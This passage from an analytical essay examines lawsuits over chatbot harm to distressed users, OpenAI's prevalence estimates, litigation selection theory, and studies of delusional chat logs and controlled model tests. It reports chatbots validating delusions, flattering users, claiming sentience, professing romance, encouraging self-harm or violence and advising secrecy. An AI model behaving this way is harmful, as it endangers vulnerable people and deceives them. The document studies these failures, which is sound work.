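Calculating a failure rate requires a denominator, the total number of conversations or users among which the failures occurred. OpenAI published part of this denominator on 27 October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that each week 0.15 percent of active users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It also estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, and that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

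The Decoder calculated that among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, these shares come to about 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. Some people belong to both groups. If the share with signs of suicidal planning is still 0.15 percent, it would be 1.8 million people at 1.2 billion users.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sensitive conversation, asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions, and looked for matching conversations in real use. It warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods improved, and that its system wrongly flags some conversations.

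A small false alarm rate can make a large difference. Suppose the true share is 0.10 percent, and the system catches 80 percent of those users but also wrongly flags seven in every 10,000 others. Among a million users, it would flag 800 correctly and about 700 wrongly. The reported share would be 0.15 percent, and nearly half of the flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI hasn't published its error rates, so we can't tell how close this invented example is to the real case.

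The estimate could also be too low. It counts users who gave explicit signs, so it may leave out someone who spoke only of going home, as Sewell Setzer did to a Character.AI character. A chatbot is most likely to fail these users, because the model may also miss the hints that a detection system misses.

OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare". The Australian Psychological Society reported that phrase alongside the numbers of people, which give a very different impression. Both descriptions are accurate, but a company presenting its own figures will tend to prefer the percentage. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was under "intense pressure to scale quickly". OpenAI defined the categories, did the counting and kept the underlying data, so outsiders largely have to trust the result.

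OpenAI's weekly estimate of 1.2 million people is hard to convert into a yearly total, because the same people may show signs of suicidal planning week after week. The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people all year, to about 62 million, if they were different people every week. The estimate doesn't help to narrow that range.

The conversations in the suits are unusual. At the global suicide rate, about 1,370 of 800 million people would die by suicide in a week. Even if all of them had told ChatGPT about their plans, there would be almost 900 users with signs of suicidal planning for each one who died that week. The court record consists mostly of conversations that ended in death or serious harm, and it contains almost none of the others.

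The rate at which chatbots fail people in crisis can't be calculated by dividing the 33 coordinated suits by 1.2 million, which gives one suit for about every 36,000 people in crisis. The suits were filed over more than a year and involve several kinds of harm, while the 1.2 million figure covers a single week of users. The ratio also depends on every obstacle between a bad reply and a filed lawsuit.

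OpenAI has not published how often ChatGPT fails users in crisis in ordinary use, which is the number that would help most. It estimates that changes to the model cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent, without giving the rate before or after. Its announcement is consistent with an original rate of either 10 percent or 1 percent. If the rate had been 10 percent, it would now be 3.5 percent, and if 1.2 million users each had one chance a week to receive such a reply, about 42,000 of them would get one. If the original rate had been 1 percent, about 4,200 would.

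OpenAI published absolute scores from a test with more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The updated GPT-5 model met OpenAI's standards in 91 percent of them, and the previous version in 77 percent. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the remaining 9 percent to 1.2 million users and conclude that the model fails 108,000 times a week.

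Clinicians also disagreed about which replies were acceptable. When several judged the same replies, they agreed between 71 and 77 percent of the time, so any failure rate depends partly on who does the judging. Experts would probably disagree much less about the worst replies in the lawsuits than about the average reply in OpenAI's test.

### Which suits reach trial

Selection continues after filing, because most suits never reach a jury. In their classic paper *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) argued that the cases that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes, because the two sides settle when they roughly agree on what a jury would do.

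Their condition for a trial is

*P*ₚ − *P*_d > (*C* − *S*) ÷ *J*.

Here *P*ₚ is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win, and *P*_d is the defendant's estimate of the same chance. *C* is the combined cost to both sides of a trial, *S* is their combined cost of a settlement, and *J* is the amount at stake. The parties go to trial when the plaintiff is more optimistic than the defendant by enough to outweigh the extra cost of a trial.

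If a family sues for $10 million and a trial would cost each side $1 million more than a settlement, they will go to trial only if the family's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the company's by more than 20 percentage points. If the chat log is ambiguous, the family might put its chance at 50 percent and the company might put it at 16 percent. The family would want at least $4 million to settle, the company would pay at most $2.6 million, and they would go to trial. If the log is so damning that both sides expect the family to win, their estimates will be close and they will settle.

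The percentages come from Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, which uses them to explain why close cases dominate trials in the model. A modest difference in how the two sides read the facts produces that 34-point gap when a case is near the line between winning and losing, but a gap of only about two points when the case is far from it.

The theory predicts that chatbot cases with the worst logs will tend to settle, while those with ambiguous logs will tend to reach a jury. Someone who follows only trials may therefore think the evidence is weaker than it is. Complaints skew the other way because lawyers lead with the worst lines they have, so someone who reads only complaints may think chatbots behave worse than they do. The Character.AI settlements fit the theory but don't confirm it, because outsiders can't compare the evidence in those cases with evidence from a trial.

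The company may also have more at stake than the family, because if OpenAI lost one suit, dozens of other plaintiffs would demand more. Suppose that in the example above a loss would cost the company $20 million, including its effect on other cases. The company would then pay up to $4.2 million to avoid a trial, slightly more than the family wants, and the case would settle. The cases left for trial would be those the company expects to win. But some parents want a public verdict more than money, and they may refuse an offer that they should accept under the formula.

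Priest and Klein are best known for predicting that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials under certain conditions, including equal stakes. Lee and Klerman (2016) proved a version of this that holds only in the limit, as both sides become almost perfect at predicting outcomes. In practice the win rate is usually not 50 percent. Priest and Klein also assumed that about 99 percent of suits settle, because only about 1 percent went to trial. But judges end many suits on motions, and Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds.

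The broader claim, that tried cases are not a random sample, has held up much better. Klerman and Lee describe a study in which experts reviewed medical malpractice claim files. Among claims that involved a real medical error, 10 percent went to trial, compared with 23 percent of claims without one. The parties tended to settle the stronger claims. But a study of contingent-fee cases in New York City found little or no selection by value, so the effect may differ between kinds of lawsuits.

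Malpractice is probably the closer comparison, because a hospital often knows more than the patient about what went wrong, and OpenAI knows more than any family about how it trained and tested its models. In theories that assume this kind of unequal information, defendants who know their records look bad are more willing to settle. If OpenAI wins the first ChatGPT trial, the verdict will be some evidence about that case and a little about the others, but it won't show that the typical claim is weak.

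### Failures and successes that never reach a court

The suits make a typical conversation with a distressed user look worse than it is, but they also leave out most of the conversations that went badly. In the invented example, Chatbot B failed 5,000 people and faced ten suits. If the quoted logs are genuine, a chatbot failed at least as many users as there are suits with a clearly harmful reply, and possibly hundreds of times as many.

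The failures that never lead to lawsuits also tend to be of different kinds. A man who spends his savings on a worthless invention that a chatbot praised may blame himself instead of suing. A teenager who slowly stops seeing friends may have no single incident to point to. If such harms are mild but common, they could add up to more suffering than the tragedies that reach court, and lawsuits would reveal almost none of it.

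State attorneys general could fill some of these gaps by collecting complaints from thousands of residents about smaller harms. But Mint noted that the eight state suits of October 2026 draw partly on the families' cases.

Lawsuits also leave out the people whom a chatbot helped. If ChatGPT persuades someone to call a friend or a crisis line and that person recovers, nobody sues, and the chat log stays in a private account. Even the plaintiffs' excerpts include some replies of this kind, such as the one in which ChatGPT told Adam Raine that the hesitant part of him was worth listening to. A full record of ChatGPT's behavior would include how often such replies work as well as how often it fails, but courts have no reason to collect evidence of the successes.

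## How court excerpts compare with logs studied outside court

Researchers have begun to study troubled chatbot conversations without relying on lawyers' excerpts. Some collect logs or written reports from people who say a chatbot harmed them, and others write their own prompts and grade the replies. None sampled users at random, but they didn't need cases that could win in court. A behavior that appears in both their data and the complaints is therefore less likely to be a product of lawyers' choices.

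### Nineteen users' logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. Some users answered a survey that the researchers advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit support group for people emotionally harmed by chatbots. Of the messages for which the researchers could identify the model, 81 percent came from chats with GPT-4o.

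These logs are much fuller than a complaint, though not always complete. Five of the 19 users supplied only one conversation. ChatGPT also creates a new branch of a conversation whenever the user edits a message or asks for another reply, and the researchers kept only one branch. The analysis therefore leaves out replies that a user rejected, a gap that also affects the Character.AI logs. Two users supplied almost half of the messages, so the researchers averaged their main rates across users to stop those two from dominating.

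The researchers wrote 28 codes, each defining something that a user or a chatbot might write. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then applied the codes to every message after reading the three messages before it. Human raters also judged 560 items, and the model agreed with their majority verdict on 78 percent of them. When the model erred, it was mostly by finding a match where the human majority did not. Among 280 items drawn at random, the model found a match in 49 and the human majority in only 25, so many of the published rates are probably too high.

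The table gives the average rate for several codes. The last column shows how many of the messages the model marked in the check were confirmed by most of the human raters.

| What the chatbot did | Average share of its messages | Confirmed by raters |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Gave the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
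| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| Claimed a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |

The result on sentience is among the best supported. Claims of sentience appeared in all but one of the logs, and the raters nearly always agreed with the model about them. This makes it more plausible that ChatGPT told Joe Ceccanti it was conscious, as his wife's lawyers allege, although only his own log can show whether he or ChatGPT raised the idea. The figure for grand significance is much less well supported, because the raters rejected most of the examples they saw.

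The chatbots endorsed delusions in 29.4 percent of their messages, and the users in 15.5 percent of theirs. This difference does not by itself show that the chatbots were leading, because a chatbot's replies tend to be longer than a user's messages and so have more room for a delusional sentence. The finding that the chatbot endorsed delusions in every log follows partly from how the researchers chose the logs. They left out logs that showed no delusions, and their delusion codes cover the chatbot's messages as well as the user's.

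Moore and colleagues report in one place that more than 70 percent of chatbot messages show sycophancy, and in another that more than 80 percent do. Even the lower figure needs careful interpretation, because one of the codes in this category covers any reply that restates what the user has written, which a patient teacher might also do.

### What followed a mention of suicide

The complaint in *Raine* does not sort ChatGPT's replies by whether they urged Adam to get help or encouraged him. Moore and colleagues did something similar for the users they studied. Two of the researchers manually confirmed that 69 messages expressed a user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm. After 56 percent of these messages, or about 40, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help within the next three messages. After about 10 percent, or seven, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

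If these figures are roughly right, both sides in *Raine* describe real chatbot behavior. Encouragement was much rarer than a reader of the complaint would expect. But the chatbot also failed to discourage self-harm in more than 40% of cases, which OpenAI's total of more than 100 referrals would not lead a reader to expect.

The count of seven harmful replies is less certain than the count of 69 suicidal messages, because the model classified the replies. In the validation check, raters confirmed only three of the ten replies it had marked as facilitating self-harm, compared with seven of the ten it had marked as discouraging it. The true number could therefore be lower than seven, but ten examples are too few to calculate a correction. Only three users each wrote five or more of the suicidal messages, so the percentages may mostly describe those three people's chats. One of the 19 users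 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The figures on violence are less reliable. The researchers confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts, and only two users wrote five or more of them. In most of the paper, they report that the chatbot encouraged violence in a third of cases, but in one sentence they give 17 percent. They may have swapped two numbers, because the chatbot discouraged violence in almost exactly 17 percent of cases.

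### Affection and long conversations

Plaintiffs argue that chatbots profess affection to keep people talking. Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at the same relative point. They continued more than 50 percent longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

These results are easy to misread as the effect of a single message. If a conversation has *L* messages and a fraction *f* of them has passed, then

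remaining messages = *L* × (1 − *f*).

The researchers compared messages at the same *f*, so any difference in how much conversation remained came from *L*, the length of the whole conversation. They therefore found that romantic messages tend to appear in long conversations. Affection may keep people talking, as the plaintiffs claim, but people who talk for hours also have more time to become affectionate. Loneliness might also lead a user both to talk longer and to express affection.

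After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. This fits sycophancy well, since the chatbot was returning the user's interest, as the Daenerys character did with Sewell Setzer.

### The 185 reports

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) is based on written reports instead of logs. The Human Line Project collected the reports through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, the researchers had 95 reports from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others close to a user. A pair of clinically experienced raters coded each report, and a third person settled disagreements.

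The raters found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those (49 percent) the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection" and say the reports can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. The 49 percent also leaves out any validation that went unmentioned, perhaps because a relative had never read the chats or a user didn't think to report it.

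Relatives and others close to the user reported isolation in 84 percent of cases, compared with 31 percent for users themselves, though the form for relatives asked directly about isolation. Users more often wrote that the chatbot had encouraged harm (21 percent, compared with 1 percent of the others). The researchers suggest that users may lose insight into their own condition, or that relatives report more severe cases.

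A bereaved family that sues starts out knowing what the relatives in this study knew. Parents can testify that their son stopped seeing people, but unless they have his log, they know little about what the chatbot wrote. If their complaint describes both, a reader should judge the two accounts separately, because the parents are describing his withdrawal from memory and taking the chatbot's replies from the log.

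More than half of the users reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. The overall figure of 32 percent is too low because the form for relatives didn't ask about diagnoses. OpenAI's lawyers could cite the diagnoses as evidence that many of these people were already ill, and the plaintiffs' lawyers could reply that the company should have designed ChatGPT with such users in mind.

The reports are also relevant to the plaintiffs' claim that all the harm in the first eight coordinated cases arose in or after April 2025. In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm reportedly began between April and September of that year. In April, OpenAI released its unusually flattering GPT-4o update and expanded ChatGPT's memory. But ChatGPT was also gaining users, and a form that opened in August would naturally attract people with recent problems.

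### The same prompts for every model

A lawsuit shows only the conversations that each user had. Nobody can find out what another model would have written to Adam Raine on the same night, or how many people sent ChatGPT a similar message and got a good answer. In a controlled test, researchers can send the same prompts to several models. They can also calculate the share of bad replies, because they collected every reply.

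Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 this way. They chose 14 opening messages, which included signs of mania, conspiracy theories and questions about AI consciousness. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user for 20 turns in each conversation. They tried every opening on both models through the ChatGPT website and through the API, the connection that software developers use. This produced 56 conversations, with 280 replies for each combination of model and connection.

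Two research assistants graded every reply, rating the strength of each instance of a behavior from 1 to 3. The team averaged the totals per turn. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Behavior | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, website | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced a delusion | 3.57 (0.71) | 1.06 (0.25) | 6.59 (0.84) | 1.02 (0.40) |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 (0.25) | 0.78 (0.17) | 1.98 (0.45) | 0.77 (0.26) |
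| Pushed back | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.44 (0.16) | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.63 (0.18) |
| Referred the user to help | 0.81 (0.37) | 0.85 (0.27) | 0.02 (0.01) | 1.50 (0.44) |

On the website, GPT-4o scored 2.51 points higher than GPT-5 for reinforcing delusions. If the two averages are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(0.71² + 0.25²), or about 0.75, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is the best evidence in these studies that GPT-4o was worse than its successor, and GPT-4o logs alone could not establish that. The difference in pushback on the website was only 0.13, with a standard error of about 0.18, so it could easily be due to chance, although Kirgis and colleagues write that GPT-5 pushed back more.

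On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the simulated users to help at nearly the same rate, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation went on. GPT-4o's decline fits OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

GPT-4o's bad behavior outweighed its good behavior in all five website conversations about conspiracy theories, but its good behavior outweighed the bad in three of five with users who showed signs of mania or psychosis. Stein-Erik Soelberg's chats included both conspiracy theories and signs of mania or psychosis, so a test that used only obvious symptoms might have made GPT-4o look safer for him than it was.

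A lawyer who wants to use such tests in court will have to account for differences between the website and the API. OpenAI says the API versions match the models in ChatGPT, but GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. In August 2025, before this audit, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good through the API, and by October that ratio had roughly reversed. A test of a model with the same name may therefore be weak evidence of what a plaintiff saw on a particular day.

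The simulated conversations were also far shorter than those in the suits, and the researchers couldn't test the memory feature that plaintiffs blame. They told Kimi K2 to let itself be led into delusional thinking, so the scores don't measure rates among ordinary users. The two human graders often disagreed, especially about harmful advice, though swapping graders didn't change the main results.

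### Simulations built from reported cases

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, started from 18 reported cases of harm, three for each of six conditions: addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They had GPT-5 turn these into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, and write messages in which each user got steadily worse. They sent the messages to GPT-5 and three models from other developers. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, then judged whether each reply made harm more or less likely.

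It rated 37 percent of the replies as making matters worse. Among replies that weren't neutral, the share was 34 percent in the suicide scenarios and 55 percent in the homicide scenarios. The models differed widely. GPT-5 improved matters in 92 percent of its replies about suicide, while Sao10K Euryale, a model popular for role-play, made them worse in 59 percent. These results suggest that the failures in the suits are not limited to one company, although the researchers tested neither GPT-4o nor Character.AI's model.

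The models did better once a crisis became obvious. Among replies that weren't neutral, the share that helped rose from 52 percent in the first stage to 65 percent in the fourth. Barron found a similar pattern in Sewell's chats, where plain talk of suicide drew safer replies than hints did.

The scenarios also have weaknesses. The researchers wrote all the user's messages in advance, so the simulated user never reacted to a reply, and the test can't show a chatbot drawing someone deeper into a delusion. An OpenAI model judged the replies, which may have favored GPT-5. Its input also included a description of each scenario and the expected harm, so its judgments weren't blind to the intended outcome.

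### The Brooks log

Allan Brooks, the Ontario plaintiff in one of the seven suits of November 2025, had shared his log with journalists before he sued. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman described it in The New York Times in August 2025. Over about three weeks that May, Brooks went from asking a question about pi to believing that he and ChatGPT had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. The journalists reported that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and that ChatGPT reassured him each time.

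His lawyers' public summary describes him in the same terms as the other six plaintiffs, as someone who wanted ordinary help until ChatGPT became a manipulative confidant. The log supports the claim that he began by seeking ordinary help. It also shows his repeated doubts, which the summary omits. Those doubts help his case, because each time he asked whether something was real, ChatGPT had a chance to correct him.

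The count of reality checks is also more useful than most counts in the complaints, because it shows both how many times the chatbot could have failed and how many times it did. "Manipulative" is still the lawyers' inference. The public also still depends on the journalists' choices about which passages to print and what to count as a reality check, though the journalists weren't trying to prove a legal claim.

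### How far the samples overlap

The Human Line Project supplied all 185 reports and some of the 19 logs. Its chief executive, Etienne Brisson, co-wrote the study of reports, although researchers at King's College London did the coding. Moore and colleagues thank Brisson and Brooks for connecting them with participants, so Brooks, a plaintiff, helped recruit for the study that most resembles the lawsuits. His own log may not be among the 19.

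Neither paper reports whether any participant has sued. Some of the 19 had appeared in prominent news stories, and the two studies gathered material during overlapping months, so one person could appear in a complaint, a newspaper, a report and a log, and be mistaken for four cases. The Human Line Project might be able to check its records for the plaintiffs' names and publish only the number of matches.

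The simulations overlap with the suits more openly. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues print six sample cases, including a 16-year-old whose details match Adam Raine's and a 13-year-old who, like Juliana Peralta, confided in a Character.AI character called Hero. The researchers treat the chatbots' contribution to the harm as documented, though no court had tested it. The models' replies are new evidence, but the researchers chose what to test partly on the basis of the lawsuits.

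If a plaintiff's full log were among the 19, it would be an excellent check on the excerpts in that plaintiff's complaint, but it would add nothing to an estimate of how many other people had similar conversations. The audit by Kirgis and colleagues is the most independent of the four studies because its prompts came from an existing benchmark and its users were simulated.

### Behaviors in excerpts, logs and tests

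| Behavior | Court excerpts | Fuller logs | Controlled tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating delusions | Quoted in the Soelberg and Lines cases | Found in all 19 logs | Reproduced; GPT-4o scored worse than GPT-5 |
| Claiming sentience | Alleged in Ceccanti's case | Found in 18 of 19 logs | Not graded in the audit |
| Professing love or attachment | Quoted in the Setzer and Shamblin cases | Romantic messages common in 14 of 19 logs | Some simulated replies validated attachment to an AI |
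| Encouraging or aiding self-harm | Quoted or alleged in several cases | After about 7 of 69 suicidal messages, by an error-prone count | Many replies worsened suicide scenarios, a broader category |
| Discouraging self-harm or referring to help | Conceded in *Raine*, seldom quoted | After about 40 of 69 suicidal messages | Reproduced in GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
| Fewer referrals as a chat goes on | Alleged in *Raine* | Not measured | Reproduced in GPT-4o over 20 turns |
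| Encouraging violence | Alleged by Soelberg's estate; not found in his public chats | Reported after a third of 82 violent messages, mostly from very few users | Many replies worsened homicide scenarios |
| Advising secrecy | Quoted in the Raine and Wan cases | No separate code | No separate score |
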